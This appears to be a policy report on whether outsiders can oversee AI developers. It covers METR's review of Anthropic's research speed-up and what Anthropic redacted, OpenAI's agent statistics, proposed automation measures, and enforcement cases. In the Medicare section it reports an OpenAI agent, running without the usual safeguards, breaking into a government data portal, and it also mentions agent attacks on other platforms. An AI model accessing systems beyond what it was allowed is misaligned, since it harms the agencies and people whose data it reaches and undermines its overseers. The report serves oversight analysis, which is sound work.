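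Published outside reviews can lag months behind a developer's current models. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on 5 November. METR had seen private material earlier, but anyone who relied on its published judgment had to wait until 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic were progressing at twice the old pace, it would have made in that time what used to be more than seven months of progress.

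Outsiders can get access sooner if developers agree. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report. However, METR is not a legal overseer, and none of the four companies had to give it access.

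Even with access to the same model, overseers would still be able to do less with it than developers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford says developers run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users. That figure is rough, but an evaluator running a few copies of a model could easily miss what thousands of copies can do together.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

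The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that since October 2025 this number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR estimated a factor of about two and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

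Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which agents can build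 and train models, and Claude continuously improves itself.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

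This is a good reason to keep the material from rivals, and arguably from the public, since faster rivals would make the problem worse. It does little to justify keeping it from a government evaluator with security clearance, because overseers need the forecasts and the details of bottlenecks to judge how long they have left to act.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also discloses that Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work.

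The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it believed privately. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

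The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. It mattered only because 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

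In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests. In both cases Anthropic was probably right that its current models were safe enough, but readers of its public reports had less reason to believe this than the reports implied.

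### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, though without an outside assessment like METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organization. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices.

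A second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November and estimated how often agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

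In September, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judges whether the agents succeeded, and that the company leaves cases with an uncertain outcome out of these rates. If hard tasks are more likely to end ambiguously, the published rates are too high. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they have been handing over more difficult work, which would hold the rates down even as the agents improve. Grouping the tasks by length only partly corrects for this.

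People were still guiding much of the agents' work. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans remain central to AI development.

The September post also describes what happened when OpenAI restricted an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its newest models, might have critical hacking abilities, and limited it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing that OpenAI devoted to certain training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but computing for experiments on other models grew by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If an overseer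 restricts one internal model, the developer's researchers may shift their work to another.

### Fourteen measures, and who can see them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures that companies and governments could track. Several matter because automation could weaken oversight inside the company as well as outside it. If AI produces more code than people can review, or researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the systems they build, the developer may miss a problem that a regulator would want to know about.

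| Proposed measure | What outsiders could see in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Published scores, mostly for released models |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | A few studies |
| Tests of whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Little; METR and Redwood Research described a related exercise at OpenAI |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Results that developers publish with new models |
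| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Outside estimates; Anthropic redacted its own |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Some results |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Apparently nothing |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI's own figures |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Some evidence from open-source projects |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Incidents that developers disclose |
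| Number and performance of researchers | Rough headcounts from public sources such as LinkedIn |
| Division of compute between activities | Rough estimates from spending |
| Compute as a share of research spending | OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labour costs |
| Actions AI may take with and without human approval | Apparently nothing |

Chan and colleagues think headcount and the division of compute are the easiest measures for outsiders to start with, though neither is a reliable guide. A company that automates most of its research might hire more people for a while, because each person directing AI agents becomes more valuable, and its headcount might fall only near the end of that process. Internal AI use can also rise because the company is growing, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the compute used to serve customers.

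The measures most useful to an overseer are usually the ones companies least want to share. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute, and compute's share of research spending. A government could collect all four without learning how any particular algorithm works.

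Staff surveys about AI speed-ups need more care than they usually get, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast has not necessarily done four times as much research. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to define precisely what it meant by a speed-up, and preferred that a third party survey the staff.

By October, Anthropic and OpenAI had published figures on several of these subjects, including productivity and the use of agents. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither had proposed thresholds on these measures at which it would limit automation. Without such thresholds, a company can report steadily rising numbers and never have to act on them.

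### Would a speed-up on benchmarks carry over to research?

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. News reports tended to omit this qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR also says that the link between benchmark scores and broader abilities is uncertain, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

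OpenAI's results support some caution, because if agents are good at watching training runs but poor at writing serving code, the weaker skill may hold up the whole project. Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code in the second quarter of 2026. Commenters on an analysis of this figure by METR researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out that if other work had taken half of everyone's time and AI could not speed it up, total output of useful code could at most double. If AI could not speed up other work, an eightfold rise would require that work to have taken at most an eighth of the time. It seems more likely that AI sped up other work too, or that much of the additional code was worth less than the code people used to write.

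This objection weakens the claim that research as a whole has doubled in speed. It is less reassuring about the future, because automation can appear to have little effect until AI takes over the last task that depends on people. Chan and colleagues warn that this final step could dramatically accelerate progress while barely changing the measures.

### Compute as a brake

Researchers need time to think of ideas and chips to test them. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but the company also had far more compute than in 2025, so AI accounts for only part of the increase.

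Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what METR's estimate would imply if compute matters this much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She assumes that labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *C*, are equally important to research output, *R*:

*R* = √(*L* × *C*).

Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. With the same compute, doubling *R* takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

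The agreement does not confirm METR's estimate, because Cotra started from it. Her model's results also depend heavily on the importance of compute. If labour had half the weight she gives it, tripling *R* would take 81 times as much labour, which is hard to believe. So either compute is a less severe bottleneck than that, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from determining whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Much the same data would fit a one-time doubling in the pace of progress, with limited compute preventing further acceleration.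 A regulator would need to respond very differently to these two possibilities.

### What rivals can limit

Competition is a better argument against one developer dominating the others than against all of them escaping oversight. Part of Anthropic's fast year may have been catching up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives catching up and a one-off increase in training compute as possible explanations for an earlier jump in capabilities. METR's access to Anthropic's data makes the compute explanation unlikely in this case. Catching up is harder to rule out, since METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the estimates may also differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

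Competition between developers helps overseers in two ways. A developer that holds a good model back for a year risks losing customers to one that releases sooner, which tends to shorten the delay *D*. An evaluator can also use one company's model to examine another's. But the first benefit depends on developers gaining more from sales than from secrecy. If an internal model speeds up research enough, each developer may prefer to keep its best model for its own staff, and competition would then lengthen the delay for everyone outside.

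### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

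On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The policy allows this, which is mostly good for a warning system, because a company that waits for conclusive measurements will raise the alarm late. But outsiders cannot check the company's expectation when its forecasts are secret, and the company could have waited another six months by expecting a little less. It could also change the baseline. Chan and colleagues described an earlier version of the policy that compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024, so a twofold speed-up may not mean the same thing under both versions.

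An overseer could require developers to report the speed-up they have observed, the speed-up they expect over the next six months, and the date of the forecast. After a few rounds, anyone with access to the reports could see whether a company's forecasts tended to be too low.

### How unreleased systems do on the five tests

Developers' hidden lead is a poor warning sign unless overseers can measure it almost as it happens. Most of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose describe automation that has already happened, and a long delay in access makes them even more out of date. Forecasts and scores on research tasks give earlier warning but are less exact. Faster research also leaves less time to respond to every other sign.

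Outsiders see very little of this lead. They know that developers have stronger models than the public does, and they have METR's estimate for one company over one year. They have no regular series for either *D* or *k*.

Some internal use is normal even when oversight works well, because a responsible developer has to test a model before releasing it. An overseer can therefore infer almost nothing from a delay of a few weeks. A delay that grew while the speed-up was also rising would be more unusual and more worrying, particularly if the developer had stopped letting outside evaluators in.

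Developers can manipulate this sign more easily than any other in this report. They decide when to release a model, which questions go into staff surveys, which baseline to use and what an outside evaluator may publish. They might understate automation to avoid regulation or overstate it to impress investors. The best protection would be a permanent inspector who has legal access to logs of internal use and does not depend on the company's goodwill to be allowed back the following year.

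As of late 2026, there is more evidence that governments lack the will to oversee developers than that they have lost the capacity. METR learned a great deal in eleven weeks with a team of two or three people, so a government could probably do the same. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. If a committee obtained the unredacted assessment and its experts could follow it, the main obstacle would have been that nobody had asked. It would be a far more serious sign if a developer defied a court order enforcing the subpoena, or if it disclosed everything and no expert working for the government could understand it.

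## Enforcement actions that fail or are never brought

A regulator that knows a developer has broken the law must still act on it. In the deterrence condition, *e* is the chance that overseers carry enforcement through after they detect a violation. Estimates of *e* based on past cases are easy to misread because regulators also lose to ordinary companies. The record also omits the most worrying failures, which are cases that nobody opened.

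Most enforcement failures against AI companies by late 2026 had ordinary causes, such as missing laws, low penalties and companies with no assets in the country that fined them. In the clearest example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, the government heard about it in September, and OpenAI will apparently face no criminal penalty because the law did not cover what happened. No frontier developer appears to have openly defied a final order from a regulator or court, though few such orders had been issued.

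### Where a case can fail

Enforcement can break down before a rule applies or at any point afterwards. Each kind of failure has an innocent explanation and a worse one:

| Stage | Common cause in a sound system | What would suggest a decisive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers weaken the rule before it applies | They doubt the rule or prefer growth | They want the rule but fear what the developer would do to them |
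| Nobody opens a case | The regulator lacks staff, evidence or a law that fits | The regulator has all three and still expects to lose |
| The regulator loses in court | The law is vague, or the regulator overreached | No expert outside the developer can prove what its system did |
| The company ignores the order | It has no assets or staff within reach | It has both, and officials still cannot make it comply |
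| The penalty is too small to matter | Lawmakers set a low cap | Any penalty that would matter would hurt the public too much |

Multiplying the rates at the three middle stages gives *e*. Suppose a regulator opens a case on 60% of the violations it detects, wins 80% of those cases and enforces the sanction in 85% of its wins. Then *e* is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 0.41. A newspaper would probably report the 80%, which makes the regulator look about twice as effective as it is.

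### Weakening a rule before it applies

New York's RAISE Act shows how penalties can be weakened before a regulator tries to enforce them. The state legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that lowered those caps to $1 million and $3 million before the act became final.

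*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU amended its AI Act to delay the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. But the amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban followed an outcry over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The delay did little for frontier developers' main business, because the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

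AI companies have been spending more to influence such decisions. According to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. About half of the roughly $37 million they have spent since the start of 2024 came in the first nine months of 2026, which is more than the US government's AI evaluation centre had to spend in a year.

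Election money is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the midterm campaign. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures are early commitments, not totals for the year. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's donation is an exception, but it is only about a sixth of the sum Leading the Future reported.

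I would be a mistake to treat spending as a measure of success, though.

Overseers would learn more about an industry's influence on legislation by comparing each bill's obligations and penalties at introduction with those in the final law than by tracking lobbying spending. American drug makers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on federal lobbying and still need a regulator's approval for every new medicine. Spending totals also miss influence that costs nothing and appears in no disclosure. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

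### The Australian Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

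The portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page without an account or password. The agent used this to read parts of the program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

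It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Period in 2026 | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

OpenAI began looking for such incidents after its agents attacked several other platforms during tests in July. Its review covered billions of agent runs. When it finally emailed Services Australia, the message arrived at 2.42am in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it in a routine sweep the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

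A law requiring notice within 72 hours would have shortened the middle period from 29 days to three, but the prime minister's office would still have heard only after 66 days. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, or addressed Services Australia's apparent failure to notice it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He promised "legal consequences", and Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Five days later the company apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

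Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a guilty state of mind. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explains that an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI, or somebody there, had the necessary intent or knowledge, even though the agent did something its operators had not directed. Hattie expects that to be very difficult. OpenAI also had no clear obligation to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

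On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese promised mandatory incident reporting and a safety regulator able to impose significant penalties. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). That would avoid Hattie's problem, since prosecutors could argue about the company's precautions instead of its intentions. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

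Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the recommendations on reporting and criminal law ask the government only to "consider" changes. The bill is due in parliament in 2027, and the government has not released the review. Bot Mutiny also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties for the June breach. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the breach.

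### Europe's first four months

The European Commission already has most of the powers that Australia is planning. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

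The EU had an early reason to use its enforcement powers. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their house in order and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

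By early December the Commission had apparently not fined anyone or recalled anything under these powers. It is too early to treat this as a sign of weakness. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million eight months after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X, in December 2025, two years after opening the investigation.

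If a developer releases a new model every six months, a two-year investigation would end four generations after the model that prompted it. A fine could still deter the next violation, but only a quick order to restrict the model could stop the current one. The unit that would have to justify such an order had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). 高 reports that only eight of the 27 national governments had named a contact point for the AI Act by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

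### Clearview's unpaid fines

European regulators have also won cases against an AI company and been unable to collect. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database using photographs it copied from the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million.

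Clearview maintains that European privacy law does not apply to it because it has no place of business in the EU. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, arguing that Clearview had ignored the regulators. Clearview had apparently still not paid the fines by then.

In 2023, a British tribunal threw out a £7.5 million fine against Clearview because it found that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on Clearview's remaining arguments. The 2023 ruling therefore did not prove that Britain was unable to regulate foreign AI companies.

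Clearview could resist because it had little in Europe to lose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have European offices, staff and paying customers, so a court could seize their money or stop their sales. Clearview's defiance, though the most blatant in the record, is therefore poor evidence of how a frontier developer would behave.

### An order that worked

Anthropic's compliance with the June export controls on its newest models is the best example of a frontier developer obeying an order it presumably disliked. That month the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart say the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

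This was much faster than the European cases. What the government achieved is harder to judge, because such negotiations leave no public ruling that explains what each side gave up. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. The public record would look much the same whether a developer made real concessions in June or persuaded the president's advisers to give in.

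A government's defeat in court should not count towards a decisive gap when it shows a working check on the government's own power. The Pentagon, for example, lost one of its two court cases with Anthropic partly because it had punished the company for its speech.

### What the maximum penalties are worth

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. Its revenue in 2026 was probably higher, which would make the fixed penalties below look even smaller:

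| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($390 million) |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.008% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.008%, then 0.023% |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $20 million a day for defying an order | 0.15% a day |
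| Australia's planned law | Not yet set | Unknown |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. In 2025, OpenAI took in revenue equal to the law's maximum penalty for one violation about every 40 minutes. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not have required OpenAI to report a break-in at a statistics portal that hurt nobody.

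Suppose OpenAI could gain $50 million by launching a product a month before finishing a safety step that the law requires. Use the earlier values of *d* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.4. Under the EU's law, the expected sanction is

0.5 × 0.4 × $390 million = $78 million,

which is enough to deter. Under California's law it is 0.5 × 0.4 × $1 million, or $200,000. California would have to prove more than 250 separate violations, each at the maximum, to have the same effect as the $50 million gain. The European fine stops deterring only if *e* falls below about 26%, and it would take less than that if the Commission imposed smaller fines than the maximum, as regulators usually do.

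Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks fines are almost useless against companies this rich and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. The example above suggests that he is too pessimistic about cases where a company has little to gain from breaking a rule, but probably right about cases where it has a lot to gain. Walsh calls OpenAI a trillion-dollar company. If breaking a rule raised a $1 trillion valuation by just 1%, the owners would gain $10 billion, about 26 times the largest European fine. Penalties based on revenue are a weak deterrent when investors value a company for what it might earn in ten years.

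Keeping a product off the market costs a developer more than a fine. If a developer with $13 billion in revenue earned a tenth of it in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost $1.3 billion in sales, over three times the maximum fine. Exclusion would also hurt European customers, which limits how often the Commission could credibly threaten it.

### Would an ordinary company have escaped too?

An enforcement action can fail because the law is weak or because the defendant is powerful. One way to tell is to ask whether the overseer would also have failed in the same case against a large company with no advantage in AI, such as an airline or a supermarket chain. If so, the failure is weak evidence about AI-empowered actors.

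Most of the cases above fail this check as evidence of a decisive gap. A supermarket with no assets in Europe could have ignored the privacy fines as easily as Clearview did. The same cap would have limited California to collecting $1 million per violation from an airline. Hattie's point about intent would protect any company, even a ten-person start-up, whose software did something nobody there intended. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the general problem "regulatory debt", which builds up when governments rely on laws written for other purposes and industries. Legislatures can reduce it by updating those laws if they choose to.

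The 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach are a partial exception. The evidence was somewhere in billions of runs on OpenAI's computers, and it is hard to see how an Australian investigator could have searched them. An airline also knows more about its operations than the police do, but investigators can usually follow its records once they have them. If only another frontier model can read the logs, the overseer depends on a developer to provide the evidence as well as to admit the breach.

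The check can also miss cases where the AI advantage mattered. An airline might have won a similar delay to an inconvenient rule, but it could not have told lawmakers that the rule would hand a decisive technology to China. If lawmakers accept that argument mainly because one or two companies control the technology, the AI advantage did contribute, even though the outcome looks like ordinary lobbying. Records of what lawmakers said when they changed the rule would help identify such cases, as would finding out whether they gave other industries the same concession.

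### Why a clean record can be a bad sign

Regulators usually don't sue when they expect to lose, so their success rates are misleading when they are outmatched, which is the situation that matters most.

Suppose a regulator detects ten violations in a year. Eight are by small companies, against which it has a 90% chance of winning, and two are by frontier developers, against which it has a 20% chance. If it brings all ten cases, it can expect to win 7.6 of them, or 76%. If it drops the two cases against frontier developers, the expected success rate in its annual report rises to 90%, because it has stopped regulating the companies it was most worried about.

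A year in which regulators bring no enforcement actions, and so lose none, is even harder to interpret because it could have any of three causes. Every developer may be obeying the law because the penalties work. Violations may be common but go undetected, just as nobody in Canberra found the Medicare breach. Or officials may have evidence and be afraid to use it.

To tell these apart, overseers need to know how many potential cases the regulator turned down. The EU has made this somewhat easier. 高 describes separate channels for the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers to report violations to the AI Office. If the Office published how many reports it received about each group of companies and how many led to an investigation, outsiders could see whether it avoided investigating the strongest ones. A regulator that investigated 60% of credible complaints about small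 developers but 10% of those about the largest would need to explain the difference.

A regulator's reason for dropping a case also matters. If the conduct was legal, a new law is needed, and if the regulator had nobody to work on the case, it needs a larger budget. If the regulator says it could not withstand the company's reaction, it is close to admitting that the cost condition has failed. It is unlikely to publish that last reason, but it might give it to a legislative committee in private.

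Overseers were still opening some difficult cases in late 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe and violated state consumer-protection and children's online safety laws. Paxton may lose, but a defeat over the meaning of a consumer law would still be a healthier sign than if no prosecutor had dared to file.

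### How enforcement records do on the five tests

Some of these signs give earlier warning than others. Lawmakers can weaken a rule years before anyone breaks it, which leaves time to strengthen it again. Court defeats come much later, and defied orders later still, so it is more useful to watch bills and cases that regulators never open than to wait for a confrontation.

Outsiders can see the dramatic events but miss the early ones, because court rulings and fines are public and decisions not to investigate usually aren't. The emails about the Medicare breach came out only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

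Individual failed cases mean little because they are common in healthy systems, and a regulator that never lost would probably be too timid. A rarer and more informative pattern is a string of failures against frontier developers while the same regulator, using the same law, keeps succeeding against other large companies.

A regulator can make its record look better by picking easy targets, and a developer can do the same by settling quietly or choosing which incidents to disclose. Mandatory reporting with a fixed deadline would give developers less choice over disclosure, although they could still avoid discovering incidents they would have to report.

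A regulator can find out whether it has lost the capacity to enforce or only lacks the will by issuing an order and seeing what happens. It could start small, by giving a leading developer 14 days to hand over the logs of one incident. The regulator would learn something with little effort if the company complied, and if the company refused and the courts could not compel it, the regulator would find that out while the stakes were still low. The AI Office's requests of 24 August were a trial of this sort, and the dates and completeness of the developers' replies would be better evidence of Europe's power over them than the size of the maximum fine.

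## Signs to watch when the government is the AI-empowered actor

The signs described so far mostly concern governments trying to control companies. But a president, a security service or an army may itself hold the strongest AI, or be able to give orders to the companies that do. The overseers are then courts, legislatures, inspectors, journalists and any officials in a position to refuse an order. Unlike a company, the executive usually commands the police and soldiers who would have to enforce a judgment against it, so a court that rules against a president relies on other officials to obey the ruling.

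By late 2026, no government appeared to have replaced a large share of its officials or soldiers with AI. Checks on the US executive had weakened, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI. The signs that did involve AI were milder. The United Arab Emirates planned to hand half its government's operations to AI agents by 2028, and US Senate offices could not use the most advanced of the AI tools that senators were discussing how to regulate.

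### Strengths that turn into dangers

Several things that help a government control a developer also make the government harder to control:

| What the government has | Why it helps against a company | Why it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Several interchangeable suppliers | It can punish one and keep working | It can replace any supplier that objects to a use |
| AI on its own servers | No supplier can switch the system off | Nobody outside the executive can see or stop what it does |
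| The power to halt any data centre | It can stop a dangerous training run | It can shut down its opponents' AI and keep its own |
| An evaluator close to the head of government | Findings quickly reach someone who can act | The head of government can bury findings about the government's own systems |

The Pentagon's move away from Claude showed that one supplier's refusal to permit mass surveillance or autonomous killing does not stop a government that has other suppliers. An evaluator that reports informally to the White House, as the US testing centre reportedly does, may be useless for checking the president even if it is good at checking companies.

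Governments need not stay weak, but an overseer should ask who else has to agree before the executive uses a power. For example, if every order to halt a data centre needed a judge's confirmation within three days, the government could still stop a dangerous training run, but it would struggle to close a newspaper's AI system for political reasons.

### How a leader could do without other people

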